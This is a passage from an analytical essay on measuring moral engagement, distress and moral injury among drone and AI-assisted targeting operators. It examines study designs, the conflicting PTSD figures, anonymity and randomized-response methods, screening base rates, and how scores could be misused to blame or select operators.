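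Operators would perform a simulated task like the one Belgian cadets performed in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, and rate their control and responsibility after a sample of decisions. They would complete the engagement and distress items after each level. An interviewer who did not know their scores would then go through two of their decisions with them. Operators would do the whole exercise three times over several weeks, to reduce noise in the behavioural measure.

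The researchers would contact everyone again after 3, 12 and 24 months. Participants would complete the Outcome Scale, a depression questionnaire and a clinical interview, and report what kind of system they had been using and what harm they had seen. At 12 months they would also repeat a set of cases without software help. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear of "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make ethical decisions under pressure because using machines gives them less practice. If that happens, operators who spent the year with highly automated systems should get worse at the unaided cases.

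This later comparison would be weaker evidence than the exercises, because commanders choose who works with which system and may give the most automated ones to their steadiest people. If those operators reported little shame, the systems' autonomy might have shielded them, as some of the people Alexander describes expect, or they might already have been hard to upset. Researchers could adjust for scores taken before the posting, but only random assignment would rule out the second explanation, and an armed force is unlikely to allow that for live operations.

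### Results that would count against the measure

When the prediction about anger failed, Litz and colleagues offered two explanations. Either the items on violated trust lacked a distinct meaning, or anger was common to both kinds of moral injury. Both are reasonable, but the second rescues the scale after the fact. An operator study should publish its tests before collecting data and say what each failure would mean. These results should count against the scores:

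- **Engagement is unrelated to conduct.** Operators with high engagement scores are no better than others at catching errors that endanger people, even after correction for noise and with enough participants to detect a modest relationship.
- **Distress ignores the obstacle.** Scores are the same whether or not operators had time to check, including among those who said that they wanted more time.
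- **Agency ignores control.** Operators report as much control when they can hardly influence an attack as when they choose the target themselves. Scores that moved with a new confirmation sound but not with a real power to refuse would be worse still.
- **The method outweighs the state.** The three questionnaires correlate more strongly with one another than each does with another measure of the same state, after allowing for noise.
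- **Accuracy looks like evasion.** Operators who correctly describe responsibility as shared, and who check every feed, receive low engagement scores.
- **The scores add nothing later.** They predict shame, impairment or poor checking no better than depression, workload and exposure to harm already do.

A measure that fails some tests may still be useful. If the engagement score distinguished between screen designs but was unstable from week to week, researchers could still use group averages to choose a design, but should not score individuals. If the distress score failed only among supervisors of autonomous weapons, it might still work for analysts. But if engagement scores were unrelated to how operators treated the people on their screens, researchers should drop that questionnaire, even if its items were highly consistent and it had the same structure in every country.

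## Would operators answer honestly, and how could their scores be misused?

If an operator reports guilt, numbness or doubt about a strike, an employer, a security officer or a prosecutor might use that report. Most of the evidence on whether such risks change people's answers comes from American drone crews and concerns PTSD, not moral engagement.

### What a truthful answer can cost

The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013) describes US Air Force rules that immediately grounded any pilot with a mental health diagnosis. The pilot could apply to fly again only after treatment and a period without symptoms or medication, typically six months to a year. Grounded pilots also lost flight pay and became less competitive for promotion. Counselling for marital problems and similar difficulties didn't have these consequences, so a pilot upset by a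 strike had a reason to talk about marital problems instead.

An intelligence analyst has no flying status to lose but can't do her job without a security clearance. She may fear that a record of treatment would endanger it, and even a mistaken fear can keep her quiet. Secrecy can also prevent her from telling a civilian therapist what happened. *Eye in the sky*, Wallace and Costello's review of research on drone operators' mental health, reports that the Air Force responded by placing psychologists with high-level clearances inside drone units. The review also lists common reasons military personnel avoid care, including fear of seeming weak and a belief that their leaders discourage it.

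Investigators could also mistake answers about moral injury for admissions of lawbreaking. The Moral Injury Events Scale includes items on whether people have violated their own moral code. Someone can do that without breaking any law, but an investigator might not see the difference. Whether an investigator could obtain the answers depends on the country and on who holds them.

These pressures can bias scores in different directions. An operator who wants to leave a squadron might exaggerate distress. On a questionnaire about moral engagement, it is usually safest to claim to care. A worried analyst might therefore understate her distress and overstate her engagement, and look like the ideal operator on both measures.

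### Where 4.3% and "under 1%" come from

People who suspect under-reporting often compare two figures for PTSD among US Air Force drone operators, 4.3% in a survey and under 1% in medical records. *The War You Never Leave*, a Military.com article, gives both without explaining the difference. It presents them just after describing moral injury, which neither study measured.

The higher figure comes from Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*. Operators rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They met the symptom criteria if they rated at least one intrusion symptom (such as disturbing memories), three avoidance symptoms and two arousal symptoms (such as poor sleep) at 3 or higher. The lower figure comes from Chappelle and colleagues' summary of a study by Jean Otto and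 Bryant Webber in the surveillance report. Wallace and Costello report three PTSD cases in that study.

| | Survey | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators | 709 pilots |
| Period | The past month | October 2003 to December 2011 |
| What counted | A pattern of self-reported symptoms | A new diagnosis in a health record |
| Result | 47 people, or 4.3% | 3 people, or 0.4% |

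More than half of the survey respondents were enlisted crew, whom the records study left out. The records study also excluded anyone diagnosed with PTSD before follow-up began, and it stopped following pilots when they left active service. Its rate of 0.9 per 1,000 is for each year of observation, although Wallace and Costello describe it as a rate per 1,000 persons. The survey instead estimated how many people had symptoms at one time, including symptoms that had begun years earlier.

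The survey also defined PTSD broadly. An operator could meet the definition with six ratings of 3 and eleven of 1, a total of 29 on a scale from 17 to 85. Researchers commonly use 50 as the cutoff for high risk, and only 17 operators, or 1.6%, scored that high. Wallace and Costello defend the broader count because people with milder symptoms may develop the full disorder later. That is a good reason to offer them help, but 4.3% is still a poor estimate of how many operators had PTSD.

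Under-reporting probably explains some of the remaining gap. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms in anonymous surveys as in health screens that identified them. But this ratio may not show how much of the gap is due to under-reporting. Dividing 1.6% by two to four gives 0.4% to 0.8%, which seems to account for the whole gap and would leave no role for the differences in people and periods. The research also compared two ways of asking about symptoms, whereas a diagnosis requires an operator to seek care and a clinician to confirm the disorder.

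Interviews by clinicians support a lower figure. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, assessed 85 pilots and sensor operators from two squadrons and found no current PTSD caused by remote warfare. A random sample of 85 would contain no cases about 2% of the time if 4.3% of operators had the disorder, and about 25% of the time if 1.6% did. But these operators could not answer anonymously, and two squadrons are not a random sample. The interviews also looked for PTSD from remote warfare, while about a quarter of the survey's respondents had been in combat before they joined a drone crew and may have had that combat in mind when they answered.

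Results also differ between anonymous surveys. In an earlier survey by Chappelle's group, 5% of 670 operators scored 50 or more on the same questionnaire, about three times the later proportion. Reluctance to see a doctor can't explain that difference. Chappelle and colleagues suggest the new psychologists may have helped, but only 39% of operators answered the earlier survey and 49% the later one, so different kinds of people may have replied. If none of the operators who didn't answer the later survey had symptoms, the true figure would be about 2.1% instead of 4.3%. If they were twice as likely to have symptoms as those who answered, it would be about 6.5%.

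Whether any of these figures is high depends on the comparison. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* claims that drone operators have as much PTSD as some combat troops, or more. But Wallace and Costello report rates of 4% to 17% among American veterans of Iraq and 3% to 6% among British personnel, so almost any figure for drone crews will match the rate in some group of troops. Otto and Webber compared drone pilots only with other Air Force personnel, mainly pilots who had deployed. Those pilots had passed the same strict selection as the drone pilots and faced the same threat of grounding, so similar rates in the two groups don't show that either group reported honestly.

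Researchers could test directly how much giving their names changes operators' answers by having them complete the same questionnaire on the same day, with each operator randomly assigned to an anonymous or a named version. The difference between the groups would estimate the effect. Without such a test, the Pentagon could find high or low rates in the study of drone crews that Congress ordered, depending on whether it relies on surveys or medical records.

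### Who sees the answers

| Arrangement | What it makes possible | What it distorts or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Estimates for a whole force, and comparisons of shifts or screens | Nobody can contact a person in trouble, and those who reply may be unusual |
| Confidential clinical use | Treatment, and a conversation about why a score is high | It covers mainly people who seek help, and operators may doubt the confidentiality |
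| Command access | Quick changes to an individual's duties or a unit's workload | Operators answer with their commander in mind |

Leaving out names doesn't guarantee anonymity. Chappelle and colleagues recorded gender, age range, rank range, marital status and shift. Their survey included 140 people from the Air Force's special operations command. Of all respondents, about 11% were women, 48% were officers and 18% worked an eight-hour night shift. If the same percentages applied to the special operations group and these characteristics were unrelated, the group would contain about one female officer on that shift. She might reasonably doubt that her answers were anonymous, especially since commanders had sent the invitation and operators could reply from their workstations.

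Unit averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a commander sees that five analysts have an average distress score of 4. One transfers out, and the next average is 3. If the other four haven't changed their answers, the one who left must have scored 5 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 8. A rule against reporting on small groups helps only if it also prevents people from comparing reports from before and after somebody leaves.

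Employers' own researchers have better access to operators, but operators may answer them more cautiously. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators and found average depression and anxiety scores below the clinical cutoffs. The researchers worked for the Israeli air force's psychology branch and the military medical corps. Even if every answer was honest, a low average can hide a few people with severe symptoms.

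For the most dangerous questions, researchers can make a single answer meaningless. Each operator privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but if *y* is the share of all operators who answer "yes", the estimated true share is

p = 2y − 1

If 55% say "yes", the estimate is 10%. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 operators, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%, compared with 8% to 12% if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The method also can't identify anyone who needs help.

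### What a positive result says about one person

Suppose a force gives a screening test for moral injury to 1,000 operators, of whom 50 (5%) have it. The test flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of those who don't (its specificity). These numbers are invented.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 142.5 | 182.5 |
| Cleared | 10 | 807.5 | 817.5 |
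| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of about 183 people whom the test flags, about 40 are affected, or 22%. Most flagged operators are well because a small error rate among the 950 unaffected people produces more flags than a high success rate among the 50 affected. Still, a flagged operator's chance of being affected is more than one in five, compared with one in 20 before the test. That is enough to justify a confidential conversation with a clinician, but not a transfer, a lost clearance or a note in a personnel file.

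Removing everyone the test flagged could also harm the operators who stayed. About 817 operators would have to do the work of 1,000, so a 45-hour week would become 55 hours. In Chappelle and colleagues' survey, operators who worked at least 51 hours a week were more than twice as likely to meet the PTSD symptom criteria. Long hours may not have caused the symptoms, but a commander who used the test this way would risk causing them in the remaining operators, while leaving ten affected operators undetected.

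The threat of removal would also make the test less accurate. If half of the affected operators who would have been flagged learned to hide their symptoms, sensitivity would fall to 40%. The test would then flag 20 affected operators and still flag about 143 who were well, so only about 12% of those flagged would be affected. Sensitivity measured in an anonymous study may therefore not apply once careers depend on the result.

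Estimates for the whole force are easier to correct. If *a* is the share flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the true share is

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, this correction changes the misleading 18% to 5%. But the researchers must know the test's accuracy precisely. If they assume a specificity of 83% instead of 85%, the estimate falls to 2%. The correction also can't identify which of the flagged operators are well.

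Wallace and Costello recommend screening drone operators partway through a tour. That could be worthwhile if clinicians have time to see everyone who is flagged. If they don't, the force would have a list of 183 operators, most of them wrongly flagged, that someone might misuse.

### How much should an operator feel?

Even a perfectly accurate test would not show what score an operator ought to have. Devitt's ideal operator is engaged but not injured. On this view, an operator should feel enough to notice the people at risk and hold back when necessary. Designers and commanders should reduce any distress beyond that.

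Keeping operators' emotions within limits has some support. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, describes the argument that drone operators can follow stricter rules than soldiers on the ground because they don't have to defend themselves. Soldiers have committed many atrocities while afraid, angry or vengeful, so stronger feelings don't always produce more restraint. Other writers worry about operators who feel too little and treat killing like a video game. Enemark replies that the few operators who have spoken publicly mostly reject the comparison. One of them, Scott Swanson, fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in 2001 and could still picture the body in the air 13 years later.

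Enemark also gives a reason to doubt that distress is simply a harm. A killing may be lawful and meet the principles of just war, yet still violate the killer's own standards. The killer's distress may then express a moral judgment, and calling it PTSD could hide the moral problem. When an interviewer asked Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, if he had PTSD, he said that "my deal is more moral injury". In a stronger version of the argument, distress is a fitting response to any killing, so someone who feels nothing after even a justified strike has failed to grasp what happened.

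An armed force that asks people to kill for it could abuse this argument by calling their suffering appropriate and doing nothing about it. But a fitting response can still need care, as grief sometimes does. Whether the guilt is fitting should determine what the care aims for. An analyst who never opened the second feed has something to regret, and a therapist who persuaded her otherwise would be misleading her. A colleague who checked everything and approved a wrong address may need help to see that the error was not hers. The two women could have identical guilt scores, so no cutoff on the scale could separate fitting guilt from excessive guilt.

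Moral engagement may also be hard to separate from harm to the operator. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) found that operators who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death were more likely to meet the symptom criteria for PTSD. That feeling may also help make operators careful. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that making operators feel less responsible would protect them.

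Suppose that researchers had measured the trade-off exactly for three screens, in a force of 1,000 operators over one year:

| What the screen shows | Missed errors that endanger civilians | Operators with lasting injury |
|---|---|---|
| A marker on a map | 30 | 5 |
| Video before the strike | 20 | 15 |
| Video before and after the strike | 18 | 40 |

Replacing the second screen with the third would prevent two missed errors but injure 25 more operators. The data can establish that tradeoff, but deciding whether to accept it requires a judgment about how much weight to give to strangers' lives and to operators' health. Someone who thinks operators ought to witness what they have done would also value the third screen for that reason, which the table leaves out.

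Comparing operators with one another doesn't avoid the problem. A rule that flagged the least engaged 5% of a squadron would flag some operators even if all of them were conscientious, and would pass 95% of them even if they had all stopped caring.

### Scores as evidence against operators

The moral crumple zone is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a failure similarly protects the machine and the organisation behind it. Devitt expects society to punish operators after incidents while the people who create and maintain the systems face little accountability. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries tend to blame disproportionate civilian deaths on individuals even when the deaths follow from rules of engagement, standard procedures and training.

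A questionnaire could make it easier to blame an operator for a program's error. Suppose an analyst reports feeling fully responsible for every strike she approves. A month later, a program merges two men's records, she approves a strike on the wrong man, and a family dies. An investigator quotes her answer as an admission that the decision was hers. But she was describing a feeling, perhaps a conscientious one, not how much control she had. If she had reported feeling little responsibility, the investigator could have quoted that as proof of carelessness.

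If an operator's answers were used against her, her colleagues would soon learn to choose the middle of the scale or refuse to answer. Researchers might then mistake their fear of the questionnaire for moral disengagement.

Scores could also help a commander get rid of objectors. In a unit of ten analysts, for example, two might think the time limit for each target is unacceptably short and report distress of 9 out of 10, while the other eight report 2. The average is 3.4. If the commander transfers the two objectors, it falls to 2, even though the time limit hasn't changed. Moving a distressed person can be kind, particularly if she asked to go, but a unit that reports falling distress should also report who left and whether the work changed.

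A force might instead select untroubled people from the start. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked an international panel to identify ethical problems in the military use of AI to enhance human performance. At a 2022 workshop, the panel expected that within five to ten years armed forces would be able to combine genetic, health and psychometric information to select or exclude people. Some members said this was already happening. The panel warned that combined records are open to misuse and that algorithms could affect some groups more than others.

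Selecting steady people for stressful work is reasonable, and air forces already screen pilots. But a low distress score can come from resilience, indifference or skill at guessing which answers the recruiter wants. A force that selected on that score alone could fill its targeting units with people who are comfortable approving doubtful strikes.

Consent is a related problem. Hereth and colleagues point out that soldiers may accept an enhancement because they fear for their promotion or don't want to seem disloyal, even if nobody orders them to. The same pressure could apply to a questionnaire. Even if participation is voluntary, declining reveals something about a soldier if the commander receives a list of those who declined.

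An armed force could use high scores to claim that people remain in control of its weapons. If operators rate their responsibility at 6 out of 7, a spokesperson might present this as proof of meaningful human control. But people can feel responsible for outcomes they can't control. In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with six useless options felt more responsible for an unavoidable crash than people with one.

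### The case for asking anyway

Refusing to measure operators' moral state would not protect them from blame, because investigators would still have the system's logs and the name of whoever approved the strike. It would also leave commanders to rely mainly on medical records. A commander who read that three pilots had been diagnosed with PTSD over about eight years could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

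Anonymous surveys have already done some good. In one early Air Force survey, 20% of armed drone operators reported clinical levels of distress, compared with 11% of airmen in non-combat jobs. Wallace and Costello believe this result worried commanders enough for the Air Force to place psychologists in drone units. Commanders could respond to the later finding about long hours by changing everyone's hours, without knowing who had reported symptoms.

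The benefits therefore don't require giving commanders individual scores. A body outside the chain of command could hold the answers, release only group results and publish the response rate. Armed forces could ban the use of research answers in discipline, promotion and selection. Clinicians could see individual results if the operator agreed. Operators would need to know these rules, including any exceptions for an immediate danger to life, before they answered.

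Researchers should also record operators' working conditions, such as the seconds available for each target, the information on the screen and what happened to those who refused. They could then present any finding that operators feel responsible alongside evidence of how much those operators could control. If the merged records led to a prosecution, evidence that the analyst had 20 seconds and no way to see the error would help her defence, regardless of what she wrote about her feelings in March.
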